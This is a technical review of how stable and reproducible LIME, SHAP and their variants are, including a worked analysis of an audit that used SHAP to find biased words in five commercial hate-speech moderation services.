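$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

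Here $x_S$ stands for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the other features. KernelSHAP normally uses the marginal, or interventional, version, which draws the other features from the background data regardless of the known values. The conditional version draws them from their distribution given the known values. Sarpong and Commey state that the two versions give the same Shapley values only when the features are independent.

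A small example illustrates the best argument on each side. Suppose half of real applicants have a high income and live in a rich postcode, and the other half have a low income and live in a poor one. One model gives a score of 0.8 for a high income and 0.2 for a low one, and ignores postcode. Another gives 0.8 for a rich postcode and 0.2 for a poor one, and ignores income. Both models give an applicant with a low income and a poor postcode a score of 0.2, which is 0.3 below the average.

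| Model | Marginal: income | Marginal: postcode | Conditional: income | Conditional: postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only income | −0.3 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Uses only postcode | 0 | −0.3 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The first row supports those who want an explanation to describe the model's behaviour on any input. The conditional values attribute half of the low score to the postcode, which the model doesn't use, so an auditor checking whether a lender's model uses postcodes would wrongly conclude that it does. The marginal values give the right answer for both models, and would also predict what happens to the score when someone with a low income moves to a wealthy area. The 2026 study *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* accepts that marginal sampling isolates the model's response to particular features, but warns that it can mislead when features are highly correlated. Analysts in that study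 rated a version that samples every missing feature independently as the clearest, despite its even less realistic inputs, but their rating is evidence that it is easy to read, not that it is accurate.

Those who want only plausible inputs can reply that the two models make the same decision for every applicant who exists. The marginal values differ only because of applicants with a low income and a wealthy postcode, or the reverse, and the training data contain none. The 2025 paper on *shapr*, a software package for conditional Shapley values, argues that a model's output on such combinations has little practical relevance. If the model is flexible, that output may be an accident of training, or even deliberate. Patel cites work by Slack and colleagues in which an adversary used unrealistic inputs to hide a biased model from LIME and SHAP.

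Some of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) argues for the conditional version only when the question is which features carry information about the prediction in the population that generated the data. For that question, it treats evaluation on unrealistic inputs as a real drawback. *InstaSHAP* (2025) objects that marginal methods give too much weight to the model's algebra and too little to the statistics of the data. An auditor who wants to know how a model works may want that emphasis. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, but KernelSHAP uses the marginal version by default, which suggests that practice is less settled.

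Conditional values are also harder for a second party to reproduce, because they require an estimate of how the features depend on each other, and two reasonable estimates can give different explanations even with unlimited samples. Conditioning does not remove seed noise either. When Hwang and colleagues reran a conditional estimator on the FT-Transformer for the diabetes data, the top feature differed in 5.2% of run pairs, compared with 7.1% for ordinary KernelSHAP in the same test. The two estimators had different sampling budgets, so this small difference is weak evidence about the effect of conditioning.

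The marginal version seems better for auditing what a classifier responds to, provided that the unusual inputs could occur. They often can in content moderation, where people write misspelt and broken sentences, sometimes to evade the classifier. The case for the marginal version is weaker for tables with impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience, because an attribution may depend entirely on outputs that will never affect anyone.

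## Methods that reduce variation between runs

An analyst can make repeated runs agree by fixing the seed, drawing more perturbations, adding outside information, avoiding random draws, or choosing the kernel width or the perturbations by an explicit rule. Greater stability is useful only if the explanation still describes the classifier, since an explainer that always returns the same explanation is perfectly stable. The added stability helps an outsider only if the method doesn't depend on data the provider keeps private.

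### Fixing the seed

Fixing the sampling seed makes a program return identical attributions each time but does not reduce the sampling error. If the seed produces the earlier toy sample, in which 55 of 100 perturbations contain "idiot", every run assigns "stupid" an attribution of about 0.38 instead of 0.40, and rerunning the program no longer reveals the error.

If the program resets the seed for every comment, all comments with the same number of distinct words get the same masks, so their sampling errors are correlated. An auditor who averages attributions over thousands of comments would normally expect seed noise to cancel out, but in this case part of it would remain.

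Someone else can repeat the random draws only with the same code, the same feature order and the same position in the random sequence. If a program seeds its generator once and then explains a series of comments, the perturbations for each comment depend on how many came before it.

A provider who fixes the seed can also choose which seed to use. If the standard error is 0.02, a provider who tries 100 seeds could typically find one that lowers the attribution of "idiot" from 0.40 to about 0.35. A later section covers seeds that the provider and a verifier draw jointly.

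Recording the seed lets others check the computation, but measuring the sampling error requires runs with other seeds.

### Drawing perturbations until the order is settled

Suppose the limit attributions of the two insults were 0.02 apart, with residuals of 0.1 as before. The gap between their estimates has a standard error of $\sqrt{2}\times 0.2/\sqrt{n}$, and a run orders them correctly 95% of the time when the true gap is 1.645 standard errors:

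$$n=2\left(\frac{1.645\times 0.2}{0.02}\right)^2\approx 540 .$$

The analyst doesn't know the gap or the residuals in advance, however, so the sample size has to come from the data.

S-LIME, by Zhou and colleagues, does this with a hypothesis test. LIME's lasso adds features to the explanation one at a time, each time taking the feature most correlated with whatever the surrogate has not yet explained. At each step, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates and accepts the winner only if

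$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\,(\hat\sigma_1^2+\hat\sigma_2^2-2\hat\sigma_{12})}{n}} .$$

Here $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ measure how strongly the two candidates are related to the unexplained part, and $\hat\sigma_1^2$, $\hat\sigma_2^2$ and $\hat\sigma_{12}$ are the estimated variances and covariance of the terms averaged in them. The constant $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The factor of 2 is needed because the test checks whether a second run would pick the same candidate, and that run would have its own sampling error. If the test fails, S-LIME estimates how many perturbations are needed for the test to pass, draws them and starts again.

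An analyst who drew 200 perturbations of the toy comment and saw a gap of 0.02 would need to draw about 1,080, twice the number above because of the factor of 2. The required number also depends on the seed, since a first sample with a gap of 0.03 would require about 480 perturbations and one with a gap of 0.01 about 4,300.

#### Results on medical data

Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest on breast cancer data with 30 features and explained one prediction 100 times with ordinary LIME. Each run used 1,000 perturbations and reported five features, but only three appeared in all 100 explanations. They then compared LIME with S-LIME over 20 runs per case. The cases included a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 hospital measurements. The table gives the average Jaccard index between runs.

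| Cases explained | Most perturbations allowed in S-LIME | LIME: top feature | S-LIME: top feature | LIME: top five | S-LIME: top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One breast cancer case | 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| 50 breast cancer cases | 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 50 sepsis cases | 100,000 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

LIME did worse in the single breast cancer case than it did on average, and across 50 cases S-LIME improved the top five only slightly. The gain on the sepsis data was large. However, LIME always used 1,000 perturbations, while S-LIME could use ten or a hundred times as many. A larger sample would also have made ordinary LIME more stable, so the table does not show how much the test itself contributed. The test does provide a reason to stop at a particular sample size.

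S-LIME keeps LIME's perturbation scheme, so it approaches the same explanation as LIME as the number of samples grows. It needs only query access to the model. Its design does not trade fidelity for stability, though Zhou and colleagues report no fidelity score. They warn that a linear model with a few features may poorly describe a recurrent network like the one in the sepsis test.

S-LIME's guarantee is weaker than its 5% error rate suggests. If five independent steps each repeat 95% of the time, all five repeat only 77% of the time. S-LIME also tests only the two leading candidates, and it retries with a larger sample after each failed test, which gives it more chances to pass by luck. When candidates are exactly tied, only the cap on perturbations reliably stops the procedure.

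The lasso adds its own instability. The additive classifier described earlier gave the same attributions for any adequate sample. But when Zhou and colleagues ran the lasso on an exactly linear function with coefficients 1, 0.75 and 0.7, the last two features entered in the wrong order in about 20% of runs with 1,000 perturbations. This happens because part of the first feature's effect is still unexplained when the second feature enters, and it acts as noise. Keeping all the features and sorting the fitted coefficients avoids this problem.

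### Prior knowledge

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, stabilise LIME by combining its estimate with a prior guess. In the simplest case, with one feature and a constant kernel weight $\pi$, the attribution is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha\pi n}\,\mu_0+\frac{\alpha\pi n}{\lambda+\alpha\pi n}\,\hat w ,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the guess, $\hat w$ is the estimate from $n$ perturbations, $\lambda$ expresses confidence in the guess, and $\alpha$ is larger when the surrogate fits better. The guess therefore counts as if it came from additional perturbations. It doesn't change with the seed, so the more weight it has, the more the runs agree.

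Suppose an analyst explains the toy comment with 100 perturbations and gives the guess three times as much weight as the data. The standard error of each attribution falls from 0.02 to 0.005, the same as 1,600 perturbations would give without the guess. If the guess for "idiot" is 0.4, which equals the limit, the attribution is also accurate. If the guess is 0.1, reruns still agree closely, but on an attribution of about 0.175, which is less than half the limit.

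As $\lambda$ grows, BayLIME's explanations approach its prior, whatever the classifier does. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior can make explanations "consistently and robustly bad", but they argue that every Bayesian method depends on good priors and that discarding evidence without a reason would be unwise.

In the BayLIME experiments, which repeated explanations of house-price predictions 200 times, BayLIME without prior knowledge was no more consistent than LIME. With a prior based on LIME's explanations of similar houses, it was more consistent, especially with few perturbations. In some settings, agreement between runs first fell as the number of perturbations increased, then rose again. Runs with very few perturbations agreed because their explanations all repeated the prior, while runs with many agreed because the data gave precise estimates.

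The extra information can also improve fidelity. For image classifiers, Zhao and colleagues took the prior from GradCAM, a method that uses a network's gradients to locate important areas. With roughly 100 to 400 perturbations, BayLIME did better than LIME, SHAP and GradCAM on insertion and deletion tests, though its lead shrank as the number of perturbations grew. In another test, they planted triggers in traffic-sign images to cause errors in two networks, and took the prior from a tool for detecting such triggers. For one network, the tool found none of the trigger's area, but BayLIME's explanations still overlapped with the trigger slightly more than LIME's did (0.406 against 0.385).

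BayLIME's prior can come from GradCAM, which needs access to the network's internals. It can also come from explanations of similar inputs, which need only queries, but someone has to decide which inputs are similar. Different priors produce different attributions from the same perturbations, so reproducing a BayLIME explanation requires the prior as well as the perturbation scheme.

### Credible intervals

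BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, Bayesian versions of LIME and KernelSHAP, report a credible interval for each attribution, a range that contains it with a stated probability under the model's assumptions. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, give the formulas for BayesLIME. It treats the classifier's output as a linear function plus random noise, with more noise for distant perturbations, and its prior places every attribution around zero. The central estimate is

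$$\hat w=V Z^{\top}Wy,\qquad V=(Z^{\top}WZ+I)^{-1},$$

where the rows of $Z$ are the perturbations, $y$ holds the classifier's outputs, $W$ holds the kernel weights on its diagonal and $I$ is the identity matrix. This is the same as a weighted ridge regression with a penalty of 1, LIME's default. So if both use the same perturbations and features, BayesLIME's attributions vary as much as LIME's. The difference is that readers can see the uncertainty. In the toy comment with 100 perturbations, intervals of about 0.34 to 0.42 for "stupid" and 0.38 to 0.46 for "idiot" would warn them not to rely on the order.

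BayesLIME also uses the intervals to decide how many perturbations to draw. It needs neither training data nor the classifier's parameters.

The main assumption behind the interval is that the surrogate's errors behave like independent noise. A deterministic classifier has no such noise, but when the perturbations are sampled at random, the surrogate's misfit makes the attributions vary in much the same way. The interval can therefore be a fair guide to the attributions another seed would give.

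However, a narrow interval is little evidence that an explanation is faithful or that the perturbation scheme is appropriate. For the second toy classifier, which gives a high score only when both insults are present, 10,000 perturbations would give each insult an interval of about 0.39 to 0.41, but these intervals would still not show the effect of deleting just one insult.

### Replacing random draws with training data

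DLIME, a deterministic version of LIME, fits its linear surrogate to training records instead of random perturbations. It groups the training data by hierarchical clustering, then uses nearest neighbours to find the group closest to the input and fits the surrogate to the records in that group. With the same data and settings, it should return the same explanation every time.

Zhou and colleagues point out that DLIME needs the training data, that the size of the dataset affects the quality of the clusters, and that an input with few close neighbours is hard to explain. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) add that DLIME may miss subtle patterns in the model. An outsider who can only query the model usually can't run DLIME because they lack the training data. If they substitute another dataset, their explanations can consistently differ from those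 based on the training data, even though both sets are repeatable.

Using real records may also make it impossible to separate the effects of features that always occur together. In the earlier lending example, income and postcode always matched, so a regression on the applicants' records alone cannot show which one a model uses. With a ridge penalty, the regression would split the weight equally between them on every run, even for a model that ignores postcode.

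Chugh and colleagues found that DLIME had the lowest stability of nine methods on all four of their tabular datasets, with Jaccard scores between 0.12 and 0.41. DLIME is designed to be deterministic, so identical runs should score 1. Something other than the sampling seed may have changed between runs, or their version of DLIME may not have been fully deterministic. They do not explain the result, so it is poor evidence about DLIME's repeatability.

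*SLICE*, a method for images, keeps random perturbations but restricts them. It addresses variation between LIME runs in the sign and rank of a superpixel's attribution. It first removes superpixels it classifies as spurious, then adapts how it perturbs the image. In its published tests, it was more consistent and had higher fidelity than LIME and BayLIME. The fidelity result matters because removing a superpixel fixes its attribution at zero, which makes runs agree even if the region has a small real effect.

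### Choosing the kernel width by a fidelity target

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) varied LIME's kernel width on a smooth curve and found that wider kernels gave more stable coefficients but lower fidelity, measured by $R^2$. In their method, OptiLIME, the user chooses a target $R^2$, such as 0.9, and the program searches for the widest kernel that meets it. If the explanation isn't stable enough, the user can lower the target and accept a surrogate that describes a larger region less accurately.

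The search tries some widths at random, then uses Bayesian optimisation to choose each new width based on earlier results. Visani and colleagues tested it on a model that predicts risk of death, trained on health records with 79 features. On a laptop, the search took 123 seconds for one explanation and 147 seconds for another, trying 40 widths each time.

Their example also shows that coefficients are hard to compare between people. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 for a 49-year-old. But OptiLIME had chosen a narrower kernel for the younger person, so the two coefficients describe neighbourhoods of different sizes, and part of the difference may come from the kernel width.

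OptiLIME assumes that $R^2$ falls steadily as the kernel widens. This assumption is plausible for a smooth function but fails for the toy comment. The values below are the limits under the kernel that Tan and colleagues studied.

| Kernel width | Attribution of each insult | $R^2$ of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| 2.3 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
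| Very wide | 0.40 | 0.89 |

Two kernel widths match a target of 0.88. OptiLIME is supposed to return the wider one, but the score it maximises peaks at both, so a search that starts at random could give an attribution of 0.25 on one run and 0.38 on another. Even if it always found the wider kernel, raising the target from 0.88 to 0.90 would change the attribution from 0.38 to 0.23. OptiLIME therefore replaces an arbitrary kernel width with a target that is easier to interpret but still partly arbitrary. To get the same explanation, two parties have to agree on both the target and the details of the search.

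Visani and colleagues also argue against LIME's ridge penalty. A penalty helps when data are noisy, but the classifier's outputs contain no noise. Removing the penalty makes the surrogate more accurate when the kernel is narrow, but did little to improve stability in Tan and colleagues' tests.

### Choosing informative perturbations

EAGLE, the method that Chugh and colleagues propose, spends a limited number of queries on perturbations that should reveal the most. It begins with ten random perturbations and fits the same kind of Bayesian regression as BayesLIME. It then generates 1,000 candidates, gives each candidate $z$ the score

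$$\pi(z)\,z^{\top}Vz,$$

sends the ten with the highest scores to the classifier and fits the regression again, until it has used 500 queries.

The matrix $V$ records how uncertain the attributions still are. Suppose every perturbation of the toy comment so far has kept both insults or removed both. The regression can then estimate their combined effect but not their separate effects, so a candidate with only one insult gets a high score. The kernel weight $\pi(z)$ biases the choice toward candidates close to the input. BayesLIME also selects candidates with uncertain predictions, but its selection does not depend on their distance from the input.

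$V$ depends only on the perturbations and their weights, so the classifier's outputs do not affect this score. Two parties with the same initial perturbations and candidates would therefore choose the same queries, and could agree on the list before sending any. However, EAGLE cannot adapt by sampling more in regions where the classifier behaves unexpectedly.

Chugh and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of features, provided that the perturbations cover all directions well enough. The proof assumes a linear classifier with random noise. For other classifiers, choosing the perturbations can change the explanation that the method converges to. If EAGLE's choices raised the share of perturbations containing one insult in the toy example from 50% to 70%, the other insult's attribution would converge to about 0.32 instead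 of 0.40.

EAGLE was more stable in the experiments, but the main comparison includes no fidelity score. The comparison uses D-efficiency, which measures how much the uncertainty in the regression has shrunk. EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to match the D-efficiency that BayesLIME reached with 500. This reduction is useful if the linear model is adequate, but D-efficiency does not depend on the classifier's outputs, so it cannot show whether the linear model fits.

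EAGLE's regression also shrinks the attributions towards zero more strongly than LIME's default does. In Chugh and colleagues' own tests, increasing this shrinkage made the results more consistent up to a point, so it may account for some of EAGLE's advantage over LIME. The comparison with BayesLIME better isolates the effect of how EAGLE chooses perturbations, since the two methods use the same regression.

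### What the 2025 and 2026 comparisons favour

Most of the methods above date from before 2025, and two later studies compare some of them with newer ones. Chugh and colleagues compared the top five features across repeated runs on 50 inputs per dataset. The table gives the average Jaccard index and includes Tilia, a 2025 method that replaces the linear surrogate with a small decision tree.

| Method | COMPAS (reoffending) | German Credit | Adult | Magic (telescope data) | MNIST (digits) | ImageNet |
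|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| BayLIME | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| BayesLIME | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| GLIME | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Tilia | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| EAGLE | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

EAGLE was the most stable on four of the six datasets. BayLIME and BayesLIME were close to LIME on the tabular data, as expected of methods that add little information or mainly report uncertainty. GLIME had the best result on ImageNet but did worse than LIME on every other dataset, so its advantage in Tan and colleagues' image experiments does not seem to carry over to all data.

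The more stable methods were slower than LIME. With 500 queries on COMPAS, an explanation took 0.11 seconds with LIME, 0.24 with Tilia, 8.2 with EAGLE and 14.6 with BayesLIME. If LIME's running time keeps growing at the measured rate, LIME could process more than 40,000 perturbations in the time EAGLE needs for 500, which would reduce LIME's standard errors by a factor of about nine. Chugh and colleagues did not test LIME with that many perturbations. EAGLE's advantage therefore matters most when queries are slow, expensive or limited in number.

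*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest decision boundary. It makes copies of the input with small random changes, alters each copy just enough to change its predicted class, and then alters it again until the original class returns. The two altered versions lie on opposite sides of the boundary, and ABLE fits a logistic regression to 150 such pairs. Khadka and colleagues tested four versions of the method on six tabular datasets, with three neural networks per dataset.

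| Method | What it needs besides queries | Average $R^2$ | Average stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE, version with the highest $R^2$ | Gradients | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| ABLE, most stable version | Gradients | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| ABLE, query-only version | Nothing | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| GLIME | Nothing | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| LIME | Nothing | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| CALIME | Reference data | 0.61 | 0.44 |

Stability here is the Jaccard index between the top five features before and after adding a little noise to the input, so it reflects both seed noise and sensitivity to the input. The most stable versions of ABLE use the network's gradients, which are unavailable to someone who can only query the model. The query-only version was no more stable than GLIME (0.901 against 0.903), although the paper states that all four versions scored higher than GLIME.

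ABLE's higher fidelity is hard to interpret because the evaluation tested each method on points from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's neighbourhood was small, and a linear surrogate usually fits better over a smaller region. ABLE also describes what would change the decision, whereas LIME describes what drives the score around the input.

Neither study tested S-LIME or OptiLIME, and in both, the proposed method outperformed alternatives that its own developers had chosen. EAGLE has the best recent evidence for an outsider who has only query access and a limited number of queries. When many queries are feasible, ordinary LIME with a much larger sample and several seeds is safer, because it reduces sampling error without changing the explanation that LIME converges to as the sample grows.

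## Explanations of content moderation decisions

When a platform removes a post, a classifier's score is often only part of the reason. The platform also sets a threshold, applies a policy rule and may ask a person to review the post. A local surrogate fitted to the score explains only the score, however stable its attributions are.

### From a score to a removal

Many websites rent a hosted classifier. The site sends it a text and receives a score for each category, such as insults or threats. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, describe three ways to use these scores. A site can show them to a human moderator as guidance, send moderators only the posts that score close to the threshold, or automatically delete every post above it. Instead of deleting a post, a site can add a warning or an age limit, or stop recommending the post.

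The information a user most wants can depend on the threshold for removing a comment. Suppose two platforms use the toy classifier, but one removes comments that score above 0.5 and the other removes those above 0.8. Both remove the comment with two insults. An analyst could fit the surrogate to the decision instead of the score, recording 1 for "removed" and 0 for "kept". The table uses all eight masks with equal weight.

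| Removal threshold | Attribution of each insult to the score | Attribution of each insult to the decision | After deleting one insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Comment still removed |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Comment restored |

Both kinds of attribution are the same for the two platforms, even though deleting one insult restores the comment on only one of them. Explaining the decision instead of the score also makes the attributions vary more across seeds. The surrogate's error on every mask is 0.25 for the decision and 0.1 for the score, so the standard error is 2.5 times as large for the decision.

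Perspective, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores a comment by the likelihood that a reader would find it toxic. Its documentation warns that a comment scoring 0.9 is not necessarily more toxic than one scoring 0.7. An attribution therefore shows which words raise this estimated likelihood, and these need not be the most offensive ones.

If a person makes the final decision, an analyst can't send that person thousands of altered versions of the post, so the surrogate can at most explain why the post reached the reviewer. This limitation affects many decisions. At the start of September 2026, the European Commission's public database held 3.8 billion statements of reasons from the previous six months, and platforms had marked only 43% of the decisions as fully automated. The total includes decisions about unsafe products and missing consumer information, so the share for posts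 and comments may differ.

### The audit of five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues used more than five million queries to audit five services: OpenAI's Moderation API, Perspective, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, Google's Natural Language API and Amazon Comprehend. They took their texts from four public datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit hate speech, while SBIC and ToxiGen contain more hate speech without slurs.

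All five services missed much of the implicit hate speech. On ToxiGen, the share of hateful texts they missed ranged from 33% for OpenAI to 75% for Perspective. They also flagged harmless texts, especially those about certain groups. Of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385.

Hartmann and colleagues applied SHAP to the misclassified texts from HateXplain and ToxiGen to find the words that contributed to these errors. They split each text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaced tokens with a mask placeholder to estimate their Shapley values. They grouped similar tokens, such as "woman", "women" and "female", and averaged the values within each group. The table lists the five groups that contributed most when a service flagged harmless ToxiGen texts.

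| Service | Harmless texts flagged | Tokens that contributed most |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | dumb, asshole, homosexuality, caucasian, rites |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | gay, kill, chinese, muslim, christians |
| Google | 39.1% | weapon, mormon, drunk, hindu, bullying |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | dumb, crap, child, breast, holy |
| Perspective | 1.2% | terrorist, a racial slur, queer, black, are |

Words for social groups made the services more likely to label harmless texts as hate. Such words appear in four of the five lists, including "gay" and "arabic" in Microsoft's list for HateXplain. When the services missed hateful ToxiGen texts, words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" had lowered the score.

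Hartmann and colleagues also ran a simpler test, which supports the main finding. They took about 35,000 sentences and replaced only the word for a group, for example "gay" with "straight". On average, "gay" raised the score by 0.24 compared with its replacement. The effect varied by group, and words for Latino people often scored lower than the corresponding words for white people.

### Whether another team could reproduce the word lists

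Hartmann and colleagues report the placeholder, the datasets, the type of tokenizer, the similarity cut-off for grouping tokens and the dates of the SHAP runs (July and August 2024). They don't state which SHAP algorithm, how many queries per text or what seed they used, though their linked code may fill some of these gaps. They repeated the accuracy and word-swapping tests after a few months, with consistent results, but don't report repeating the SHAP analysis.

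The researchers chose SHAP partly because they believed that, unlike LIME, it does not select perturbations at random. This is true of the Partition Explainer but not of KernelSHAP. The two algorithms also divide credit differently, so a team that guessed wrong about which one the researchers used could get different attributions even without seed noise.

The number of queries per text must have been small. Hartmann and colleagues later examined 2,014 of the misclassified texts by hand, a 5% sample, so there were about 40,000 to explain. Even if all five million queries had gone into SHAP, each text would have received about 125. A text of 19 words, typical of these datasets, has more than 500,000 possible masks. If the algorithm sampled masks at random, the attributions for a single text were probably noisy.

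The interpretation also depends on which score SHAP explained. For the accuracy tests, Hartmann and colleagues used the highest score among the categories that best matched each dataset. Google's service has separate categories for religion and belief, health, finance, and firearms and weapons, and the paper lists them all among its hate speech configurations. If the explained score included these categories, "hindu", "mormon" and "weapon" would raise it even when the service worked as Google intended. Including them might also help explain why Google's service flagged so many harmless texts about Jewish and disabled people. The other services have no such categories for religion or health, so this possible confusion does not affect their results.

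Another team working only from the published description could not reliably reproduce the attribution of a particular word in a post, and would probably get somewhat different top-five lists. It would likely still find that words for social groups raise scores, because the word-swapping test shows this without random masks. Hartmann and colleagues also cite earlier research that found the same problem in other classifiers.

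Comparisons between services are less certain. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased in the word-swapping test, yet its SHAP list contains "gay", "muslim" and "christians". Both results can be right because the SHAP analysis covered only errors. OpenAI's service flagged few harmless ToxiGen texts, and words for social groups may have been prominent in those few. Also explaining some correctly classified texts would have shown whether the same words raised scores there without crossing the threshold.

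### How stable one text's explanation is

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, tested LIME on individual texts. They trained three language-model classifiers (DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa) on each of three datasets: film reviews, descriptions of medical symptoms and short texts labelled for gender bias. They varied the number of perturbations from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one from the default of 5,000. In a separate test, they reran LIME on unchanged texts and counted how many of the top words remained.

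| Texts | Average length in tokens | Average similarity to the default explanation | Perturbations in the rerun test | Top words that remained after a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | 11 | 82% | 1,500 | 87% to 93% of the top two |
| Medical symptoms | 29 | 84% | 2,500 | 76% to 88% of the top three |
| Film reviews | 230 | 71.5% | 4,500 | 82% to 83% of the top five |

The ranges in the last column cover the three classifiers. Film reviews, by far the longest texts, had the lowest similarity. With fewer than about 4,000 perturbations, even small changes in the number produced very different explanations for these reviews.

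Burger and colleagues do not establish what causes this instability. Sampling error is the likely cause, and it would also explain why the results were worst for the longest texts.

The similarity figures are probably values of rank-biased overlap, which Burger and colleagues use to compare explanations. This measure compares two ranked lists and gives the most weight to the top. They tuned it separately for each dataset and spread the weight over more words for film reviews. Part of the gap between 71.5% and the other two figures may therefore come from the measure. The difference between 82% and 84% means little.

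Researchers also replaced a few words in each text, choosing replacements that changed the explanation but preserved the meaning and the predicted label. Explanations for film reviews then kept 72% to 75% of their top five words. Rerunning the explanations on the unchanged text had already lost 17% to 18%, so roughly two thirds of the total loss would have occurred without any rewording. In a test on hate speech, small rewordings that kept the label could also change the top-ranked words. Two users who post nearly the same message could therefore get different explanations for why their posts were removed.

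### Two attribution methods on harmful comments

Explanations can also differ because analysts use different methods. Dhara and Sheth's *Beyond Accuracy* (March 2026) compared SHAP with Integrated Gradients on a RoBERTa classifier. Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a neutral baseline to the actual text and adds up how strongly the classifier's output responds to each token along the way. It needs access to the network's internals and uses no random perturbations.

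Dhara and Sheth trained the classifier on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments and tested it on 4,000 others. It classified 94% of the test comments correctly, but only 316 of them were toxic, so labeling every comment harmless would have been 92% accurate. The classifier missed 120 of the toxic comments and flagged 118 harmless ones.

SHAP mostly highlighted a few conspicuous words, such as insults, while Integrated Gradients spread its attributions across more of the text. In one comment that the classifier correctly judged harmless, the top three tokens under Integrated Gradients were "away", "war" and "to", which would tell a moderator little. SHAP's lists were easier to read, but SHAP attributed some false alarms to a single political or negative word.

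Dhara and Sheth discuss selected examples and report no agreement score, so their comparison doesn't measure how often the two methods disagree. Their summary table gives one pattern for each kind of prediction instead of one for each method. They acknowledge that attributions can vary with the tokenizer, the perturbations and randomness in the model. Without reruns, a reader can't tell how much of the difference in any example comes from noise in SHAP. The general contrast between short and diffuse lists probably reflects the methods themselves, which measure different things.

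Testing which method better describes the classifier also requires choosing how to alter the text. In *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024), Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer compared LIME, Integrated Gradients and an attention-based method on two BERT classifiers. They deleted the four tokens that each method ranked highest, one at a time, and measured how much the predicted class's probability fell. LIME performed best overall, partly because it also builds its explanations by deleting words. A test that replaced words with plausible alternatives might have ranked the methods differently.

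### Why averages can recur when single explanations do not

Seed noise raises a word's attribution in some posts and lowers it in others, so averaging across posts cancels much of it. Suppose a word has a limit attribution of 0.03 in every post that contains it, and the estimate from a single run has a standard error of 0.05.

| Posts averaged | Standard error of the average | Chance that the average has the wrong sign |
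|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 27% |
| 10 | 0.016 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.005 | About one in a billion |

Two teams could therefore agree that a classifier penalises the word and still disagree about many individual posts. The calculation assumes the program makes new random draws for each post.

In practice, a word's limit attribution also varies from post to post. If this variance is $V$, and an auditor explains $N$ randomly chosen posts with $m$ perturbations each, the variance of the average is approximately

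$$\frac{V}{N}+\frac{c}{Nm},$$

where $c/m$ is the seed variance of a single explanation. The product $Nm$ is the total number of queries. With a fixed total, the second term stays the same however the auditor divides the queries, but the first term shrinks as the number of posts grows. An auditor who wants the overall pattern should therefore explain many posts with few perturbations each, provided that each post gets clearly more perturbations than it has words. This gives the most precise average but the noisiest individual explanations. The audit's small number of queries per text was thus a reasonable choice for finding words that matter across thousands of posts, though a poor one for explaining any single post.

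Averages are much less reliable for rare words. Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ToxiGen texts, so its list in the audit is based on about 47 posts, which may be why it includes "are". Fragments such as "uts", "illo" and "unce" in the audit's other lists may also have ranked highly by chance.

Choosing the words with the highest average attributions makes this problem worse. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 rare words that have no effect, each word appears in only one post, and each attribution has a standard error of 0.05. The largest of the 1,000 estimates would typically be about 0.16, enough to outrank a common word with a true average of 0.10. A deterministic algorithm would remove the seed noise, but a rare word's rank would still depend on the few posts that happened to contain it. Auditors can reduce the problem by setting a minimum number of posts per word and reporting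 the standard error next to each average.

Counts based on single explanations can be wrong even in a large sample. When Hartmann and colleagues examined the 2,014 texts by hand, they used the highlighted tokens to decide why a service had made each error. For example, they recorded a stereotyping error if a neutral sentence mentioned a group and only the group's name was highlighted. If seed noise highlights another word too, the sentence no longer fits this category. These miscounts mostly lower the total, so they don't cancel out. The two coders agreed fairly well, with a kappa of about 0.6 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But they looked at the same explanations, so their agreement doesn't show whether new explanations would have led to the same counts.

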